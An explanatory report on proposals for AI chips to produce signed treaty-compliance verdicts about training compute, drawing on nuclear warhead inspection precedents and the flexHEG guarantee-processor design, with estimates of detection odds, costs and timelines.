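# Computing treaty compliance verdicts inside secure chip hardware

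## What a hardware compliance verdict is

A hardware compliance verdict is a signed pass or fail statement about whether an AI chip's work followed an agreed rule. A protected processor in or beside the chip checks the work and signs the result. Researchers on AI governance have proposed such verdicts as a way for states to check whether others are following a treaty without reading their code. No treaty uses them today. Some of the technology already runs in commercial data centres, where it protects cloud customers' secrets, but much of the rest exists only as designs.

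A hardware compliance verdict is meant to let one state show another that it is keeping a treaty without revealing its secrets. Suppose two rival states with data centres full of AI chips agree that neither will train an AI model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Each wants evidence that the other is keeping the limit, but neither will hand over its code, training data or models, since a foreign inspector who can read a model can also copy it. Arms control has faced the same problem. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks recalls that the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests, the category that required intrusive verification. With a hardware verdict, the state that runs the chips, the prover, gives a sealed device access to everything, and the other state, the verifier, receives only the device's answer.

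### The rule and the machines it covers

The relevant chips are accelerators, designed for the multiplications and additions that make up nearly all the arithmetic of AI. Most descend from graphics processors (GPUs). Nvidia's H100, a data-centre accelerator from 2022, can perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A cluster is a set of accelerators, often thousands, with links fast enough for them to work on one job.

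Training builds or changes a model. The cluster runs data through the model, measures the error, adjusts the weights (the numbers that hold what the model has learned), and repeats this for weeks or months. Inference runs a finished model, for instance to answer a question. One answer takes very little computation, but a popular service produces so many that inference can keep a large cluster as busy as training would. A busy data centre therefore doesn't prove a violation.

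A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. The total number of FLOPs measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But developers report these totals themselves, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no independent technical mechanism for checking them in the EU, the US or the UK. Treaty proposals set their ceilings anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, according to a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) in *How to Catch a GPU*.

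The operation count is a stand-in for danger. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use it because a better rule, such as international approval of a developer's safety case, is hard to specify while AI safety is so poorly understood. A verdict based on the count therefore doesn't directly establish whether a model is safe. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even after proving a model took fewer than some number of operations, one would still need a separate argument that the number is related to the risk.

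### From workload to verdict

Before any training starts, the two states write the rule as a program, called a checker, that takes records of the chips' work and returns pass or fail. Experts on both sides read its source code. Each side then computes the program's hash, a short string that any computer can derive from a file of any length. Changing one letter of the file produces a very different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If a distant machine can prove the hash of the program it has loaded, the verifier knows whether that program is the agreed checker.

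While the workload runs, the cluster or a device attached to it writes records such as operation counts, traffic between chips and snapshots of the weights. The prover keeps these records and sends out only their hashes. Each hash is a commitment, because a record that the prover later changes will no longer match its hash. If the prover mixes a random number into each record before hashing it, the verifier learns nothing about the contents from the hash. Without that number, the verifier could guess likely contents, hash the guesses and compare.

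Commitment also reduces the amount of checking needed, because the verifier can check a random sample of the records to which the prover has already committed. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that works this way, using network taps (devices that copy the traffic between chips) to gather the evidence. A prover who has falsified 1% of the records escapes a random sample of 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

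The checker has to see the secrets, so it must run somewhere that both sides trust. One candidate is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor isolated so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter what runs there. Another is a guarantee processor, a small auditable chip beside the accelerator in a sealed casing. In the system overview, the preferred machines have no network connection.

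When the checker finishes, the protected processor writes a short statement and signs it with its private key. Anyone who holds the matching public key can confirm that this private key signed this exact text. The statement needs to name the rule, the result, and the chips and period covered, and to include the hash of the checker. It should also contain a random number that the verifier sent beforehand, so that the prover can't resubmit an old passing result.

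The private key is the root of trust, meaning that all the later checks depend on it. Nvidia burns such keys into the H100 at manufacture, and the chip can use them for remote attestation, which means signing a report for a distant party on what the hardware is and what software it has loaded.

The verifier checks the signature, the hash and the random number, and confirms that the period follows the previous one without a gap. If all of this holds, the verifier has good grounds to believe that a device with a genuine key ran the agreed program on certain records and that the result was a pass. The verifier sees none of the workload, but it has to trust the maker of the key, the casing around the key, and the match between the records and what the chips did. A rival state may find the key's maker the hardest of these to trust. Beijing has little reason to rely on a secret that an American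 company put into a chip, and Washington has little reason to rely on one from a Chinese company. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip verification. They also list an unsolved problem, which is how to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design.

### Wrong, forged or leaking

A verdict can be wrong even when every component works as designed. For example, clusters often perform the same calculation twice, and a checker that counts both copies could fail an honest prover. A prover can also disguise forbidden training by making its records resemble permitted work. If 100,000 chips each produced a verdict every day and the checker wrongly failed only one in a million, an honest state would be accused about once every ten days.

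A forged verdict has a valid signature but makes a false statement, because somebody has extracted the key, altered the checker or fed it invented records. Ansari cites the repeated successful attacks on SGX, the TEE in many Intel processors, as a warning about how hard such isolation is to achieve. Forgery is harder to prevent under a treaty because the prover has the chips in its own building. Nvidia designed the H100's existing protections for cloud computing, and they do not cover physical attacks on the chip. A state with a good semiconductor laboratory could open a chip and edit its circuits, though Ansari thinks it implausible that even a state would do this to thousands of chips one by one. He worries more about a back door that is added during design or manufacturing and affects a whole production run.

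The third failure is a leak. A one-bit pass-or-fail verdict reveals little, but the system that computes it handles everything the prover wants to hide. An attacker can infer something about the data in a protected program from side channels such as the processor's power draw and the timing of its calculations. To the prover, a verification device is also foreign equipment in a sensitive building, and it might contain a hidden transmitter. More detailed records make wrong verdicts rarer but leaks worse, and Ansari regards perfect privacy and perfect verification as fundamentally in tension.

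### Chips outside the system

Even a correct, genuine and leak-free verdict covers only the chips that produce it. A state could pass at every declared data centre and still train the forbidden model in an undeclared one.

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory divide enforcement into three problems. Escape from control means that a monitored facility breaks the rule. Uncontrolled acquisition means that newly made chips never reach a monitored facility. Hidden capacity is the chips that already exist in places nobody monitors. Verdicts address only escape from control. Uncontrolled acquisition looks manageable for now because so few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all the advanced logic, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the necessary lithography machines.

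Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden capacity to be the first problem that becomes unsolvable. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model requires less computation, so a treaty would have to lower its ceiling over time, and smaller facilities could then violate it. Those facilities are harder to find if they are unmonitored, though monitored chips stay as easy to watch as before. The first three columns below give Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates. The last column divides 10²⁴ FLOP by the chips' peak speed. Real training runs reach well under that peak and would take perhaps two or three times as long.

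| H100 equivalents | Power draw | What shows from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for the size of the building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 116 days |

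A container's worth of H100s could break the strictest proposed ceiling in about a year. The detection estimates in the table are rougher than they look. The claim that satellites find facilities above 10 MW rests on one open analysis, whose classifier caught every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may detect more than that, but a state that deliberately hides its chips may also be harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents. Public records give only a loose upper bound on the number of hidden chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten would expect something like a million to remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

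### Covert and overt cheating

A verdict's usefulness also depends on the kind of cheater. A covert cheater wants to break the rule while appearing compliant, so being detected hurts it. An overt cheater accepts the consequences in order to get the model, so it expels the inspectors, removes the devices and trains in the open.

Ansari argues that governance hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as an attack leaves evidence for inspectors to find later, as with the nuclear safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. This standard is sensible against a covert cheater but close to useless against an overt one, who does not care about broken seals. Verdicts are still useful against an overt cheater, because the other parties will notice when they stop arriving. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could treat a refusal to cooperate as a presumed violation, as nuclear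 non-proliferation practice does, and define it as a breach in its own right.

The verifier then gets a warning, and its value depends on the treaty's compute ceiling. A declared cluster of 10,000 H100s used to break the treaty could pass a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP within days, leaving most governments little time to respond. The same cluster would need more than three years to pass a ceiling of 10²⁷. Some designs would delay a violator by having the chip disable itself when someone opens its casing, or stop working when a licence expires. These features go beyond verification into enforcement, and Ansari expects states that import their chips to resist them as a threat to sovereignty.

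### The position in December 2026

No state or international body operates a verdict system for an AI treaty. The United States and China agreed at their May 2026 summit in Beijing to hold government talks on AI safety, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Verification is still at the research stage in both countries. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with American and Chinese contributors, concludes that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

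Ansari considers on-chip operation counting, proofs of training and the guarantee processor technically plausible, but notes that they lack working prototypes. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the hardware to spread widely enough. Harack and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, some of them on existing hardware. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because Harack and colleagues' methods also include on-site inspectors, cameras and human intelligence.

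The closest legislation is the US Chip Security Act, which covers where chips go, not what they compute. It would require exporters of advanced AI chips to track the chips' location or keep checking the stock at its destination, on terms that the Commerce Department sets, in order to detect smuggling. In Koopmanschap and Barten's terms, it addresses uncontrolled acquisition. It was still a bill in early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed, and Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that the text was due within days.

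The final wording of the Chip Security Act may differ from the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a critical reading by a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, quotes that version at length. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would count as such a mechanism, so the chips themselves might need no new features. The audits need not be random or at short notice, which Rehman considers a basic mistake. The department could also keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, but would not have to. Rehman would make that record compulsory, partly because a future treaty's inspectors could use it.

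## Nuclear warhead inspection with pass/fail instruments

The closest precedent for a hardware compliance verdict comes from nuclear arms control. Since the late 1980s, weapons laboratories have built instruments that measure the radiation from a warhead or its plutonium, analyse the data and show an inspector only pass or fail, sometimes as a green or red light. Specialists call the hardware and procedures that hide the data an information barrier. The state that owns the warhead, known as the host, corresponds to the prover, and the inspector corresponds to the verifier.

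US-Russian treaties have mostly limited deployed weapons, which inspectors can tally by counting the silos, submarines and bombers that carry them. A treaty on stored warheads, or on dismantling them, would need a way to distinguish a warhead from a dummy. Radiation measurements can do this, but detailed ones would also reveal how much plutonium or uranium the weapon contains and how it is arranged. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), worry about revealing such information has kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years.

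### Three questions about plutonium

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on the Trilateral Initiative, which was meant to let the agency monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons. The IAEA's *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014) reports 98 joint events in those six years. Shea's *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) explains that the agency needed credible, independent assurance, but its inspectors were to have no chance of learning design secrets.

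The instrument that came out of this work, the AVNG, checks a closed container for three attributes. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, list them as the presence of plutonium, a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, as in weapon-grade material, and a mass above an agreed threshold. A germanium detector sorts gamma rays by energy to identify plutonium and measure the ratio, since each isotope emits gamma rays at its own energies. A neutron counter registers neutrons that arrive in bursts from single fissions, which shows how much plutonium-240 is present, and the ratio converts that figure into a total mass. In this attribute approach, the computer compares the results with the thresholds and outputs only yes or no.

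To protect the host, the design puts everything in shielded cabinets and keeps measurements only in memory that goes blank without power. A "security watchdog" cuts the power if anyone breaks in. To reassure the inspector, the instrument has an open mode, which displays the raw data from unclassified plutonium samples, and a secure mode for classified items. The watchdog has no data link to the measuring computers, so they receive no signal about which mode is on and can't be programmed to falsify results only in secure mode. In 2000 American scientists demonstrated a prototype to a Russian delegation. They measured two unclassified samples in open mode and a real weapon component in secure mode, then used secure mode to remeasure whichever of the two samples the Russians chose.

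Secrecy made the prototypes hard to repair. Some faults appeared intermittently in secure mode but never in open mode, where diagnostic information was available, and the teams spent a lot of time hunting for them. Langner and colleagues suggested sending error codes through a one-way link to a display that only the host can see. The link would assure the inspector that the host wasn't using the display to tamper with the instrument.

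### Certification and authentication

The host and the inspector must both trust the same instrument. The host must be sure that it cannot reveal secrets, by design or by malfunction, and establishing this is called certification. The inspector must be sure that the pass/fail light reflects a real measurement and that the instrument has no hidden switch, and establishing this is called authentication. Kütt and Glaser (2019) concluded in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that no instrument had satisfied both parties at once in thirty years of research.

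The host's and the inspector's checks of the measuring device conflict. The host will want to examine the device closely before it goes near a weapon, perhaps without the inspector present, and *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) calls that examination a prime opportunity for the host to tamper. The inspector would like to take the device apart after the measurement, but by then it may contain secrets. Letting the host supply all the equipment protects the host's secrets but leaves the inspector unable to trust the result. In *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), a researcher told Princeton Engineering that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the machine turn green on demand.

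### Joint design

One remedy is for both sides to design the instrument together. The AVNG is the best test of this because its designers came from rival nuclear powers. *AVNG* (Smith and Macarthur, 2019) reports that Russia's VNIIEF weapons institute built the final version with American money and demonstrated it in 2009, seven years after the Trilateral Initiative ended. *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke, 2010) describes meetings twice a year and monthly calls, which Luke still thinks were too little contact. He says the work took much too long, partly because of budgets and politics, and that many of the people changed. Luke concludes that adversaries can design such a system together, but only with a great deal of effort. For authentication, the Americans insisted on joint measurements of plutonium standards, which he considers less than ideal.

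Britain and Norway, which are allies, had an easier time. In 2007 they began the first such collaboration between a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe two prototypes of a jointly designed barrier, one built in each country. Each showed green if it found the declared material and red if it didn't, then deleted the data. In June 2009 the two countries tried the barrier in a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. The Norwegians played the nuclear-armed host, the British played the inspectors, and a cobalt-60 source stood in for a bomb's plutonium. The inspectors used the barrier four times as the mock bomb went through dismantling. It showed green each time, and they reported high confidence that the declared object had gone through the whole process.

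That confidence rested partly on goodwill. The host had supplied all the equipment used inside the facility, and nobody authenticated it. None of the measurements could show that the object had originally been a bomb of the declared type, which the two governments call the initialisation problem. A second exercise, in Britain in December 2010, went worse. The British, now the hosts, had instructions to put security first, and they would not discuss how the containers were built or hand over plans of the facility. The Norwegian inspectors never developed a strategy to rule out a faked measurement.

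By 2015, after trials on real samples at Dounreay in Scotland, the improved barrier could check whether plutonium was weapon-grade. The team also wrote the software in both the high-level language Ada and assembly code to see which version would be easier to authenticate. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still describes the barrier as a research tool that would be challenging to use in the field.

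### Spare copies and old processors

Designing an instrument jointly can lead both sides to trust the design, but the inspector still has to trust the particular unit being used. One solution is to make identical copies and choose one at random. The British-Norwegian barrier is built from modules, and before a measurement the inspector can ask the host to swap any of them, then check the removed parts thoroughly.

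Suppose a host makes ten copies of a device and doctors one. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the other nine apart. The inspector has a one in ten chance of picking the doctored copy for the measurement, and otherwise finds it among the nine. If the host doctors two or more, the inspector is certain to find at least one. Random selection can also protect the host when the inspector's side makes the copies, because the host can open the nine spares and look for a hidden memory or transmitter.

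All this assumes that opening a copy reveals the tampering. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out that nobody can currently fully inspect digital hardware with features smaller than a micron, which includes essentially all modern processors. Its experiment instead used analogue circuits that measured only agreed portions of the neutrons' flight times. These measurements distinguished a depleted-uranium hoax from highly enriched uranium with high confidence.

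Kütt and Glaser kept the digital processor but chose one from the 1970s. Their barrier runs on an Apple IIe home computer, whose 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502, mapped its whole circuit and rebuilt it transistor by transistor. A chip this limited leaves little room for a hidden program, and it is implausible that anyone in the 1970s planted a back door to defeat a warhead inspection that nobody had yet designed. Earlier barriers were much more complicated, and one American system ran Windows XP.

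The Apple uses the template approach, in which the instrument compares an item with a trusted reference. It records 262,144 gamma rays in two to three minutes, sorts them into twelve energy bands and computes

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

where Mᵢ is the count in band i for the inspected item and Tᵢ the count for the reference. A large value means a mismatch. Kütt and Glaser made 150 measurements of a cobalt-60 source that matched the reference and 150 of the same source with some weak caesium-137 added. The two sets of scores were clearly separate, so a threshold of 100 divided them. These were small laboratory sources, and the prototype included two new circuit boards, one of which digitised the detector's signal. The argument from age doesn't cover those boards, although their designs are public.

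### Comparing warheads without measuring them

An information barrier has to protect a secret that the instrument has already recorded. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed never recording the secret. Glaser and Goldston explain the idea with marbles in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2015). Peggy has two cups and wants to convince Victor that they hold equal numbers of marbles without telling him the number. She secretly fills two buckets so that adding a cup would bring each to exactly 100. Victor chooses which cup goes into which bucket, then counts the marbles in both. If the cups match, he finds 100 in each bucket and doesn't learn how many the cups held. If the cups differ, Peggy can prepare a bucket to suit each one, but Victor will pour them into the wrong buckets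 half the time. Five rounds cut her chance of going undetected to 1 in 32.

In the nuclear version, the cups are a reference warhead, which the inspector might pick from a deployed missile, and a warhead awaiting dismantling. The buckets are sets of neutron detectors, which are tubes of gel in which a fast neutron can turn a tiny droplet into a visible bubble. They contain no electronics to hack. With nothing in the beam, a detector would collect N_max bubbles, a number both sides agree on. A warhead blocks some of the neutrons, so the detector behind it would collect only N_exp bubbles, a number that is secret. Before the inspection, the host privately exposes each detector to neutrons until it holds about N_max − N_exp bubbles. The inspector then chooses which set goes behind which warhead. If the warheads match, every detector ends up with about N_max bubbles.

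The random noise doesn't give the secret away either. Bubble counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, and two independent Poisson counts add up to another one:

Poisson(N_max − N_exp) + Poisson(N_exp) = Poisson(N_max)

The secret N_exp cancels out. An inspector could have produced the same kind of numbers at home with a random number generator.

In an earlier paper, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013), Glaser, Barak and Goldston simulated the method on an unclassified test object with tungsten rings. To represent a fake, they replaced the tungsten with lead. They set the test to reject 5% of honest items, and with 60 to 65 detectors it missed fewer than 1% of the fakes.

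Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then built a small version at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). In place of warheads, they used patterns of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a hood, with seven detectors behind them and an N_max of 1,191. The last column of the table gives the probability that an honest item would deviate at least this much by chance.

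| Inspected item | χ² over seven detectors | Probability for an honest item |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 0.47 |
| Pattern swapped left to right | 453 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | 133 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 17.9 | 0.013 |

The inspection would catch the last fake if the treaty allowed 5% false alarms, but not if it allowed 1%. Philippe and colleagues recommend a tighter criterion or repeated tests for such borderline cases. They also recommend further research with real nuclear materials.

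They also worked out the host's best strategy for cheating. With ten items, the host submits nine fakes, nine detector sets prepared to match them, and one honest set for the reference warhead. The inspector assigns the sets at random, so the honest set goes to the reference warhead one time in ten. Otherwise at least one item is tested with the wrong set. If a mismatch goes undetected 10% of the time, the host's total chance of escaping detection is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Repeating the test lowers this chance.

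A panel led by Sandia National Laboratories in the United States reviewed the proposal and found gaps. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, note that the protocol proves only that the items are alike. Unless one is known to be a warhead, all of them could be identical empty containers. The test can also reveal secrets if it goes wrong. A slight misalignment leaves the outlines of the warhead in the counts, and if the beam fails to switch on, the inspector sees the host's entire secret preparation. One proposed fix is to tip all the detectors into a box before counting, to hide which position each came from. Glaser and Goldston suggested photographing the detectors without developing the film. The host could check the detectors privately for leaked information before releasing them, and the inspector could later use the photographs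 to confirm that nothing had changed.

### From warheads to AI chips

Random selection works well for AI chips because there are so many of them and the verifier can destroy a few, which it can't do with warheads. A prover who wants to hide a large training run has to doctor a lot of chips. If 1,000 of the 10,000 chips in a cluster are doctored, opening 30 at random has only about a 4% chance of missing them all. The verifier can also choose at the last minute, for example by picking which records to check after the prover has committed to them. The weak point is recognising a doctored chip once it is open, because comparing chips won't reveal a back door that they all have.

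Vintage processors are too slow to monitor a modern chip's computation directly. The Apple IIe handles about 2,000 gamma rays a second, while an H100 can perform about a billion operations in one clock cycle of the Apple's 6502 processor. An old chip could check whether a final total exceeds a limit, but both sides would still have to trust whatever produced the total. The auditable guarantee processor is a compromise between a vintage chip and an ordinary modern one.

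The neutron protocol is also a poor fit for a compute treaty because it needs objects that are supposed to be identical, such as two warheads of the same type. Training runs usually differ, and a treaty would permit any number of different workloads below its compute ceiling. Checking a ceiling is closer to the Trilateral Initiative's check on plutonium mass, where an instrument has to handle secret data to compare a measurement with a threshold. Cryptographers are trying to avoid the need for such an instrument in AI verification by using zero-knowledge proofs about the computation itself.

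The other big difference is that an accelerator is in constant use. A warhead inspection takes minutes or hours, with both parties present, and the host can wipe the instrument afterwards. An accelerator works for years in the prover's building and might issue verdicts every day, so small leaks could add up. Marleau and colleagues had the same worry about the neutron test, where tiny alignment errors could gradually expose the design even if every test passed. Hardware faults are routine in large clusters, so the prover would need something like the AVNG's private error display. Seals are also a problem. In the 2009 exercise, some began to peel off the painted walls, and the two governments thought the method might work for short periods but that longer ones would need new ideas.

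## The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee design

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would give AI chips something like a permanent information barrier. Each accelerator would share a protective casing with a small processor that monitors its work, checks it against rules and signs the result. David Dalrymple of ARIA, a British government research funder, came up with the concept. A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, made the case for it in August 2024. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues published a fuller interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the same month. ARIA then commissioned a three-part report, which appeared in April 2025.

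The design has become less ambitious since Dalrymple's original proposal, in which chips would enforce an internationally agreed set of rules by themselves and never report to anyone. According to the memo, this would remove any need for chip registries or human inspections. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, judged this infeasible, at least for early versions, because a chip can't observe malicious intent and complete trust in locks and software that had never been widely used would be unjustified. Their revised design keeps automatic enforcement as an option but can also be used only for verification. In that case, the chip's owner uses the device to prove a claim, such as a compliance verdict, and sends the proof to whoever needs it.

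### The processor, the interlock and the casing

The guarantee processor is a general-purpose computer, much smaller and simpler than the accelerator beside it. It doesn't have to compete on speed, so its makers could publish the whole design without giving away trade secrets. It holds the signing key, a reliable clock and a source of random numbers. Its main job is to reduce detailed records to a short claim, for example that a model took fewer than a given number of operations.

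The interlock is a component on the accelerator's data path. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a version in which all data and instructions must pass through the interlock to reach the accelerator, and the guarantee processor reads them from a buffer on the way. The verifier then needs to trust the accelerator's inner workings less. The interlock also shows how chips cooperate, which matters because each accelerator in a huge training run, viewed alone, seems only to multiply matrices.

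The sensors in the casing, or secure enclosure, detect only signs of a break-in and collect no data about the workload. The guarantee processor can use five kinds of data about the workload, depending on how it connects to the accelerator.

| Data | What it shows | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | the model's weights and intermediate results, and so its architecture | a skilled prover might fake what an external device reads |
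| Instructions | the programs sent to the chip | useful only if the chip really executes them |
| Network traffic | how chips divide a job among themselves | doesn't show the calculations inside each chip |
| Performance counters | operation counts, memory use and link use | they come from the accelerator, which is hard to audit |
| Power draw | the rough type of work | imprecise, though faking it takes physical changes |

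Combining several kinds makes cheating harder, since the prover has to falsify all of them consistently.

An interlock closer to the accelerator's core can monitor more data but must work faster. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring chips over Nvidia's NVLink connections, and 128 over PCIe, the standard connection to the wider network. Ideally, the interlock should encrypt all data leaving the casing so that nobody outside can read or alter it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take computing power equal to about 11% of the chip's own for the memory traffic, 3% for NVLink and 0.5% for PCIe. These are order-of-magnitude figures, and dedicated encryption circuits might be more efficient.

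To turn this data into a verdict, Petrie and Aarne recommend that developers declare each large operation as the chip performs it. The guarantee processor would pick some operations at random, read the relevant data from the accelerator's memory, repeat part of the calculation and compare the answers. Nvidia's Blackwell, the successor to the H100, has 192 identical computing units, and they suggest a guarantee processor about as powerful as one of these units. If it rechecked one operation in 192, a prover who misdeclared 1,000 operations would escape detection with probability (191/192)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.5%. At their rough estimate of ten operations a second, one chip would perform 1,000 operations in less than two minutes.

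That calculation assumes the readings from memory are genuine. At a kilobyte per declaration, the method would also generate a gigabyte of records a second across 100,000 accelerators, so no single device could keep the log for a whole cluster and the devices would have to share the checking. Petrie and Aarne call this kind of logging the most significant breakthrough a research project could make, but say it needs a lot of research before anyone could deploy it.

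### Four ways to add it to a chip

Petrie and Aarne compare four routes.

| Route | What changes | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | the chip or its circuit board includes a guarantee processor | best security and access to data | needs the chip's designer and years of preparation |
| Retrofit | someone adds a device to a finished accelerator or replaces one of its parts | works on existing chips | easier to detach or deceive |
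| Firmware | the manufacturer reprograms small processors already in the accelerator | quick, and the signals stay inside the chip | outsiders can't easily audit a proprietary chip |
| Software | a program in a TEE on the host computer records the work | quickest | can't stop the owner running other software |

Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator also helps against smuggling, because nobody can divert accelerators before the processor is installed. But outsiders can't easily examine a guarantee processor that is spread throughout a proprietary chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest confining it to a separate block whose design the maker could publish.

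Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part for outsiders to modify in a retrofit. It sits between the accelerators and the wider network, and it can read an accelerator's memory directly. Amazon already installs its own network cards in Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks. However, the 72 chips in a rack exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the network card, so the card would have to reconstruct that traffic from the accelerators' memory. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's security features also blocked outside devices from reading that memory.

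Firmware is the low-level code that runs a device's components. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors each, and one of them has access to everything on the chip. These processors accept only code that Nvidia has signed, so a firmware-based design depends on Nvidia. An attacker with physical access to the chip may be able to defeat the signature check by disturbing the voltage while it runs.

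The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were already working on the software approach in 2025, using hardware keys to sign records of how a model was trained. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would withstand a sophisticated actor with unrestricted physical access. They see it as a stopgap for international use and a way to develop the checks that dedicated hardware would run later.

### The 2027 goal

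Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale deployment by 2027 because companies planned to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030, and AI developers might go on using the same hardware for years afterwards. But they estimate that integrated hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the chipmaker starts work. Adding it to all the leading accelerator designs might take one to four years, and older chips would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier development. If the chipmaker had started in April 2025, the process would have finished between the end of 2028 and early 2033. If it starts in January 2027, the process would finish between autumn 2030 and the end of 2034.

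Older chips would lose their importance as new ones were added, even if none were scrapped. Epoch AI's data showed Nvidia's installed computing power multiplying by about 2.3 a year, and at that rate the chips in use today would make up only a tenth of the total after 2.7 years. If growth slowed, this would take longer. The estimate also applies only to a treaty concerned with the largest models. Under the strictest proposed ceiling, 10,000 leftover H100s could still be used to break the rule, however small their share of the world's computing power.

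The firmware and retrofit routes are faster. Petrie and Aarne thought a dedicated project might deploy a system within two to four years if integration proved straightforward, which would be 2027 at the earliest, counting from April 2025. They estimated the project would cost $10 million to $100 million. The labour estimates for the system's four parts total roughly 40 to 90 person-years, excluding integration and adversarial testing.

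Progress since then seems to have fallen behind the 2024 memo, which expected compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In their interim report, Petrie and colleagues described work on a proof of concept that used off-the-shelf components and was not intended to meet all the security requirements. It cost less than $5,000 a unit, mostly for the AI processor. By April 2025 there was a prototype that measured an accelerator's power draw from outside, which is much simpler than an interlock. Ansari's 2026 assessment still listed the guarantee processor among the mechanisms without a working prototype.

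Work on individual components continues. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites two proposed solutions, one from TamperSec, a venture working on tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators, and the other a memory component that would monitor an accelerator's memory traffic. None of these sources describes a frontier accelerator with a guarantee processor, interlock and secure enclosure working together, and large-scale deployment during 2027 now looks very unlikely.

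### Tamper-evident and tamper-responsive casings

A tamper-evident casing shows inspectors afterwards that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responsive casing detects the attack and reacts immediately. A verdict about past work needs only tamper evidence, as long as inspectors visit. A guarantee about future work must also constrain someone who cheats openly, so it needs a tamper response that disables the accelerator.

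Tamper evidence is simpler to build. Petrie and Aarne propose adapting seals and cameras from nuclear safeguards, and estimate the work at 2 to 10 person-years. Attackers have apparently defeated some Cold War seals, but defeating the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's chips without being noticed would be much harder than defeating one.

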